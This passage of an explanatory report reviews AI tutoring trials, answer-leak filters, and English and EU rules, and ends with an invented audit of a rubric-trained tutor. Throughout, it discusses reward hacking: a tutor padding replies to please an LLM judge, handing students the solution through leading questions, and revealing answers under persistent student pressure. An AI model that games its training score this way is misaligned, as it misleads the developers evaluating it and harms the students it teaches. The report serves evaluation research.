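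The tutors were not shown the questions on the second test, but their prompts included instructions to maximise learning "measured by their score on a LATER post-test" and to keep that aim out of conversations with students. Tutors also received the whole first test with the correct answers, and each question on it had a counterpart on the second test with the same subtopic, format and difficulty. A tutor could therefore concentrate on those 27 kinds of question. That is sensible preparation for someone about to take the GRE, but it leaves open whether the student's mathematics improved more widely. A test that also covered topics outside the lesson would help to show whether it had.

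Choosing prompts by their test results can also fit a tutor to the test, even if the tutor never sees the questions. The researchers used their pilot results when choosing prompts for the main study, which is ordinary practice. But if a developer did this hundreds of times with the same test, the final prompt would suit that test's peculiarities. The developer would need a new test to find out how much of the gain was real.

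### Better on the next question, no better after ten weeks

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a London company with a mathematics practice platform, tested AI tutoring in British classrooms in 2025. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes how LearnLM drafted replies to students and a human tutor reviewed them. According to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), students who had this supervised AI got 66.2% of new problems on later topics right, compared with 60.7% for those who had a human tutor alone. Because human tutors reviewed the replies, the trial can't show how well LearnLM would have worked without them.

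Eedi and Google DeepMind followed it with a trial seven times larger, of 1,179 students in ten UK schools. From April to July 2026, students spent one lesson a week practising on Eedi's platform. Whenever they got a question wrong, they received one kind of help, which stayed the same throughout the study:

- the platform's standard remediation, with no conversation;
- a typed chat with an expert human tutor;
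- a chat with an AI tutor whose messages a human approved;
- a chat with an AI tutor that also had a summary of the student's past misconceptions and work habits.

Students answered 56–58% of similar follow-up questions correctly after tutoring of any kind, compared with 43% after standard remediation. But among the 916 students who took Star Maths, a broad standardised test, before and after the ten weeks, those with AI tutors improved no more than those who practised without tutoring. Students with human tutors scored slightly lower than both groups. The summary of past work made little difference, perhaps because the AI already had information on the misconception behind each wrong answer.

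The follow-up question resembles the test that Macina and colleagues used to train EDUARDO, in which the student gets a similar problem just after the conversation. In Eedi's trial, scores on the follow-up question rose by at least 13 points while the broad measure didn't change, so a tutor trained or chosen on follow-up questions would have looked like a clear success.

The gain on follow-up questions may still have been real. If tutoring raised success by 14 points on topics that make up a tenth of Star Maths, the total score would rise by 1.4 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Tutoring also takes time, and The 74 reports that tutored students probably covered less material in more depth. On a broad test, lower scores on topics they never reached could offset their gains on the topics they studied.

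Tutoring may also have affected girls and boys differently, which the averages don't show. Tutored girls did slightly better on Star Maths than girls who only practised, while tutored boys did worse than boys who only practised, especially with human tutors. The researchers treat this as tentative. They suggest that some boys may see a chat after every mistake as a sign of failure, and that typed tutoring may suit confident readers and writers.

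### A gain in schools and a loss at college

Two studies that Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released in October 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the first, a study of Goblins, a math practice website available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped through text, speech and a shared whiteboard. About half the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end state-style test than similar students who did less.

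The study compared students without randomly assigning them. Students who keep up with their practice may be more motivated to begin with, and might have scored higher without Goblins. The organisation that commissioned the study hopes to run a randomised trial to find out.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report a randomized study of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at Maryland. Half the instructors added a study assistant based on GPT-4o to their course pages. In courses where both groups of instructors taught sections, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation in online course activities by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss of grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college. Across all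 courses, the loss was smaller and the evidence for it was weaker.

Bartanen, an education professor, disputes the paper's interpretation in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). Bartanen points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Most instructors left it in its default mode, which gives direct answers, and only two ended the term with it set to guide students towards a solution. Bartanen argues that a tool used so little should have had almost no effect on average, so a large negative effect isn't believable on its face.

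Arithmetic supports the objection. If 15% of students used the assistant and access lowered only their grades, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 standard deviations to produce a class-wide loss of 0.37 standard deviations. That would take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class.

The harm could have happened in another way. Offering an official assistant may encourage students to use other chatbots they already had access to, or change how instructors run a course. With 15 instructors in each group, differences in teaching or marking could also have affected the results. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of what students can do without help, because where participation or homework counts, a student can lose marks while knowing just as much as before.

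Students appeared to use the assistant more for searching than for lessons. In a conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, the researchers classed 73.8% of requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% as practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% as seeking feedback on the student's own work. The university's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had produced no clear findings. Maryland has held off on offering the assistant to all students.

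### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the trials is probably due to differences in what the comparison groups did. StudentBench's control group watched unrelated videos, while students without the tutor in most of the other trials practised the subject.

*One Click Away* reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions, and it was set up to coach them rather than give answers. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that Khanmigo did not improve performance beyond what Khan Academy practice achieved alone.

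A trial led by the economist Philip Oreopoulos had a somewhat better result. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes the trial, in which more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County used a practice program called NUMI, with or without AI help. Some also had to show mastery of a skill before moving on. FutureEd reports that students with both AI and the mastery rule scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than those with conventional computerised instruction. Students with AI alone did not score highest. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got a higher share of them right.

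| Trial and tutor | Comparison group | Unaided test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, 13 AI tutors in each section | Unrelated videos | Straight after one hour | +6.15 points |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Practice with usual resources | After the practice sessions | None |
| *One Click Away*, Khanmigo | Khan Academy practice | Mathematics performance | None |
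| *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, NUMI with AI and mastery | Conventional computerised practice | One week later | About +3 points |
| The 74, Eedi's AI tutors | Practice with standard remediation | Broad test after ten weeks | None |

The differences come from separate tests and aren't on a common scale. Still, the largest gain came from the only trial in the table that compared tutored students with students who did no work on the subject.

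#### Guardrails

In Turkey, restrictions on giving answers eliminated a 17% loss. Experiments with adults suggest one reason. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, participants who lost access did worse than those who had never had it, and gave up more often. The researchers propose that instant answers teach people to expect them. Some participants may also have resented losing the tool partway through, which wouldn't affect a student who knew from the start that the exam would be unaided.

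Restricting access to a tutor can also reduce learning, as the assistance dilemma would predict. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam that paid for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor from the start, and others could use it only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those with restricted access. This restriction delayed help instead of filtering out answers, so the result doesn't contradict the Turkish one.

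#### Motivation and use

The students in Fischer and colleagues' trial had a reason to learn. Their reward depended on a test they would take alone, so copying from the tutor would have gained them nothing. A student with homework due has different incentives and may use the same chatbot just to finish the assignment.

Contractor and Reyes found a lasting gain among students who used AI as a tutor, which fits this pattern. But their experiment randomised whether the 210 undergraduates had access to AI, not how they used it, so the comparison between kinds of use is less reliable than the overall result. Students who chose to ask for explanations might have remembered more anyway.

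Trials also differ in whose results they count. StudentBench excluded AI sessions in which the student sent fewer than three messages or made fewer than five attempts at practice problems. Restoring nearly all of these sessions hardly changed the comparison with human tutors, so the exclusions don't seem to have made the AI look better. But with them, StudentBench estimates the effect of using a tutor, while Maryland measured the effect of offering one. If a tutor adds 6 points for students who use it and only 15% do, the average gain among all students offered it is 0.9 points. The low uptake of hints in real chats suggests that even some users would not get the full benefit.

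#### Time and the type of test

A tutor is most likely to show a benefit on a narrow test taken soon after the lesson. StudentBench tested the same subtopics within minutes, and Eedi's follow-up questions closely resembled the one the student had just got wrong. The null result came from Star Maths, which students took after ten weeks and which covered far more of the curriculum. Forgetting and the test's breadth both explain some of the difference, but none of these trials separates their effects.

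However, short-term tests don't always favour AI. Participants in Liu, Christian and colleagues' experiments did worse within minutes. Immediate testing favours a tutor when the student has spent the lesson solving problems, but even an immediate test can reveal when the AI has solved them instead.

### Harm without reward hacking

Lower exam marks alone can't establish reward hacking, because the tutor may not have been trained or selected to raise any score. In a trial in Turkey, students practised with an ordinary chat interface that, as far as the published accounts show, nobody had trained to raise their practice results. General assistants are meant to answer questions directly, but in this homework-like practice, direct answers replaced the work students needed to do. The reward used to train such an assistant may have worked well for its original purpose but been wrong for a classroom.

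Eedi's human tutors had no training reward to exploit, yet their students scored slightly lower on Star Maths than students who practised without a tutor. Lost practice time could explain the difference, and it would affect an AI tutor's students in the same way. At Maryland, most students in courses with the assistant never opened it, so its replies can't have harmed them directly.

A trial that finds no harm to students doesn't rule out reward hacking. A tutor might have helped students considerably before training but only slightly afterwards, because it learned to lead them through tiny steps. The trained tutor would still look beneficial compared with no tutoring.

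To show that training on a score reduced learning, researchers would have to randomly assign students to the same tutor from either before or after that training. They would then test both groups unaided, preferably some weeks later and partly on topics the tutor had not covered. If the trained version scored higher on its reward but its students learned less, the general effects of using a tutor, such as over-reliance, lost time and weak motivation, could not explain the gap, because both groups would have had one. The models that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with and without a leakage penalty would suit such a trial, but so far they have taught only simulated students.

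## Checks before release and official standards

A trial with students takes months, but a developer can change a tutor's prompt in an afternoon, so developers also need quicker checks. Some of these can run on every reply before the student sees it.

### Filtering replies for leaks

A reward gate acts during training. A release filter acts afterwards, by inspecting each reply and replacing any that gives away too much. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, built a filter that works in five steps:

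1. The platform decides which of five levels of help the student may have at this point.
2. A language model writes a reply.
3. A rule-based checker searches the reply for the answer, other numbers and equations from the solution, the decisive operation and signs of encoded text.
4. In the stricter mode, a second language model reads the whole conversation alongside the solution, to catch leaks that build up over several messages.
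5. If either check fails, the student gets a fixed message written in advance for that level of help.

For 1/3 + 1/4, the five levels could look like this:

| Permitted help | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Ask for the next step of reasoning | "What has to be true of two pieces before you can count them together?" |
| Point to a subgoal | "Look for a size of piece that fits into both thirds and quarters." |
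| State a general concept | "You can only add fractions when the pieces are the same size." |
| Name a procedure | "Rewrite both fractions with a common denominator." |
| Give a worked solution | "4/12 + 3/12 = 7/12." |

The system unlocks the worked solution only if a teacher's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's own policy allows it. In 40 test cases, the student either claimed to have permission or had permission for a different problem, and the system kept the solution locked every time.

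The filter logs the student's situation, the level of help, any permission, the original reply, each check's reasons and the message the student received. A school investigating a leak can use these logs to find out whether the platform allowed too much help, the checks missed something or the fixed message caused the leak.

Kadir first tested the filter on 599 replies from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. Three Gemini judges looked for leaks, and a majority of them flagged 181 of the original replies. The strictest version of the filter reduced that number to zero, but it replaced 581 of the 599 replies, including at least 189 of the 207 that no judge had found fault with. Average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

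A looser version of the filter, using only the rule-based checker, replaced 503 replies and left 11 flagged. Adding the second model made no reliable difference. Two simpler tutors did well without a filter. One used only prewritten messages pointing to a subgoal. A majority of judges flagged none of them, and they scored slightly higher for helpfulness (1.37) than the strictly filtered replies. The other was a Gemini 2.5 Flash tutor with its own prompt, which had 19 replies flagged and scored 1.90 for helpfulness. It differed from the main tutor in both model and prompt, but the result suggests trying those changes before blocking most of what a tutor writes.

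The rules also fit the test cases too closely. On 200 invented replies, the first version of the checker caught 40% of leaks and passed only 20% of safe replies. Kadir revised the rules until they got every case right, then tried them on 200 new cases with encoded answers. They caught none of the leaks in the new set. The second model, tested later, caught 83% of those leaks.

For a stricter test, Kadir set the method in advance and ran 480 conversations in which a student tried to extract the answer. The full filter cut the number of conversations with a leak from 42 to 8 and replaced 336 of the tutor's 800 replies with fixed messages. The second model made 219 of those replacements, so it may be more useful against persistent students than it was in the first test. Four of the eight remaining leaks came from students who repeatedly halved the range of possible answers. In one conversation,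 the filter introduced a leak.

All of these counts depend on the AI judges, which disagreed widely. In the 480 unfiltered conversations, one judge found 275 leaks and another found 16. Three people then read 240 items from before and after filtering. At least two of them saw a leak in 27% of the originals and 13% of the filtered versions, so by their count the filter roughly halved leakage. A majority of the AI judges had caught only about five of the 48 items that most of the people called leaks. The people agreed with one another only moderately, and Kadir treats their ratings as exploratory. Still, the AI judges clearly can miss leaks even when they flag none. Kadir did not test whether students learned more with the filter than without it.

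### Standards for schools in England

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards for developers and for schools choosing tools. The department updated them on 19 January 2026, adding a section on cognitive development. Under the standards, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should begin with hints or partial steps, ask for the learner's own thinking, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". Learners should need a teacher's approval, or at least some extra effort, to switch to a mode that gives answers more freely.

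The department also expects products to report to teachers how often learners ask the system to think for them and how much of the thinking it does. Its examples include clicking to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an autocompleted answer and choosing an option such as "complete this for me". Other standards rule out flattery, unjustified confidence and designs that prolong use to increase engagement.

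A tutor could follow the rules on answers and still give away the solution through leading questions. If it guides a student to 4/12 + 3/12 one question at a time, it has revealed the solution gradually and asked for input at every step, and the student has done nothing on the department's list of examples. The default could also keep a complete beginner from seeing a useful worked example, although the department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material.

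Most of these standards concern behaviour, but two come closer to requiring evidence of learning. Suppliers should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", and developers should publish a child-development impact plan that includes outcome measures and review dates. The department doesn't ask for an unaided test, a comparison group or a minimum gain, so a developer could apparently choose a rubric score as its outcome measure.

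Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools already in schools did not yet meet the new standards. The department is working with Oxford researchers on practical examples of what the standards mean, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites contributions to this work.

### The EU's rules on evaluating learning

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes in this class systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", even when the results are used only to steer a student's learning.

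The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this more narrowly. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its evaluation counts towards a grade or qualification, as when a program marks exams or proposes marks to a teacher. A tutor that only gives feedback is not high-risk unless teachers use grades from its reports to decide final marks. Having a person review the output isn't enough to exempt a system.

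The draft also excludes tutors that adjust difficulty to a student's performance, although the Act's reference to steering learning could be read to cover them. The guidelines are not law. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Developers have longer to comply than the Act originally allowed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date of the amendment that delayed the duties. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the duties apply to high-risk educational systems from 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

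Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* lists all the duties, including managing risks, using representative data, keeping automatic logs and enabling people to oversee and override the system. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and must state its accuracy in the instructions.

The Act doesn't specify the metrics. For a marking program, the obvious choice is agreement with human markers. The program that gave three points out of five to a tidy answer of 2/7 would do well on that measure if the human markers used the same rubric. The Act therefore requires evidence of how well a system performs its task, but not of whether students learn.

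### What the makers of study modes publish

Neither the English standards nor the AI Act requires randomised trials, but Google and OpenAI have both run them on their study modes. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a preregistered trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Mathematics results improved by 0.258 standard deviations, counting every student offered the tool, whether or not they used it.

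The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) also reports that the students came from 12 schools in one district. The trial provides evidence that students learned from lessons that included Guided Learning. To find out whether Guided Learning's step-by-step questions caused the gain, Google would have to compare it with ordinary Gemini in the same kind of lesson.

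Google also publishes evidence of how its tutor behaves. Google Cloud reports that LearnLM beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in expert comparisons of simulated lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports the earlier British trial, which is harder to classify because human tutors screened every message before it reached the 165 students.

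OpenAI's trial involved more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. They used one of two versions of study mode or ordinary online resources without AI. Tech Defused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that only the microeconomics students gained.

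OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* argues that test scores are too narrow a measure. OpenAI has developed a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford researchers, and is checking it in a randomised trial. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reports that the suite tracks persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, as well as how the model and the student behave.

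The Durham commentator is wary of a company that invents a new measure to show its product works. Persistence is worth measuring because Liu, Christian and colleagues found that AI help could reduce it. But if OpenAI tunes study mode to score well on its own suite, outside researchers will need a test that students take without AI help and that OpenAI has not used for tuning.

Trial results also apply only to the version that students used, and a later version may teach better or worse. The Department for Education expects developers to test each new version for safety before release, but does not expect them to repeat a learning trial.

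### An audit of a tutor that scores 92%

Suppose a company trains a fractions tutor called Stepwise on a teaching rubric. An LLM judge passes 92% of the trained tutor's replies, compared with 79% before training. An auditor then applies five more checks to both versions. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass the rubric | 79% | 92% |
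| Conversations that give away the solution | 24% | 38% |
| Replies that pass the rubric at equal length | 79% | 80% |
| Equal-length replies that pass with a second judge | 65% | 63% |
| Conversations that state the answer under pressure | 20% | 46% |
| Score on an unaided test a week later | 58% | 52% |

The leakage count covers 300 conversations with a cooperative simulated student. A conversation counts as a leak if the tutor leaves the student only arithmetic, even if it never states the final answer. The trained tutor states the final answer in only 4% of conversations, but in 38% it leaves the student no more than a step like 4/12 + 3/12. Teachers read 60 of the 186 conversations in which the leak detector found nothing, and they found leaks in six. If the rest are similar, the detector missed about 19 leaks and the true rate is about 44%. The count does not include unhelpful tutoring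 that leaks nothing, such as a string of empty questions.

Training also lengthened the average reply from 60 words to 140. The auditor cuts 200 of the longer replies to 60 words for the length-matched comparison, removing greetings, praise and repetition but keeping the teaching. The judge passes 80% of the shortened replies, so padding accounted for 12 of the 13 points that training added. This comparison reveals the judge's verbosity bias but not leakage, because a short reply can give away as much as a long one.

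Next, a second judge from a different model family scores the shortened replies. The auditor has already checked that this judge doesn't reward padding or empty questions. The second judge passes only 63% of the replies, and the two judges disagree mostly on 80 that end with a stock question such as "How do you know?" The first judge passes 72 of those and the second passes 40. Of the other 120 replies, the first passes 88 and the second 86. This suggests that the first judge rewards tutoring phrases, though teachers would have to read the disputed replies to confirm it. Both judges read one reply at a time, so neither can detect when a whole conversation leads the student through trivial steps.

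When the student keeps asking for the answer, the trained tutor reveals it 46% of the time. The leakage count missed this weakness because its student cooperated. The test with the persistent student doesn't measure how many real pupils would push this hard. It also doesn't include a pupil who insists that 2/7 is correct, so the auditor would need a separate test to check whether Stepwise gives in to that kind of pressure.

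For the unaided test, the auditor randomly assigns 600 pupils to three equal groups. One uses Stepwise from before training, another uses the trained version, and the third practises with an answer key and no tutor. A week later, all the pupils solve new problems such as 2/5 + 1/4 without help. The first group averages 58%, the second 52% and the third 51%. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point loss between the first and second groups is about 1 to 11 points. Training on the rubric has raised the tutor's score but reduced learning, and the trained tutor is not measurably better than practice with an answer key.

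The unaided test can't show which fault caused the loss. Disguised telling, padding and empty questions are all possible causes, and without the earlier checks the company wouldn't know about any of them. The company could correct one fault at a time and repeat the test. It could also add a release filter, but would then have to test pupils with the filter on, in case the fixed messages taught them even less.

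If the company keeps adjusting Stepwise until it passes these checks, it may only be fitting the tutor to them, as Kadir's rules fitted their first 200 cases. The next audit should therefore use problems, conversations and test questions that the company has not seen.
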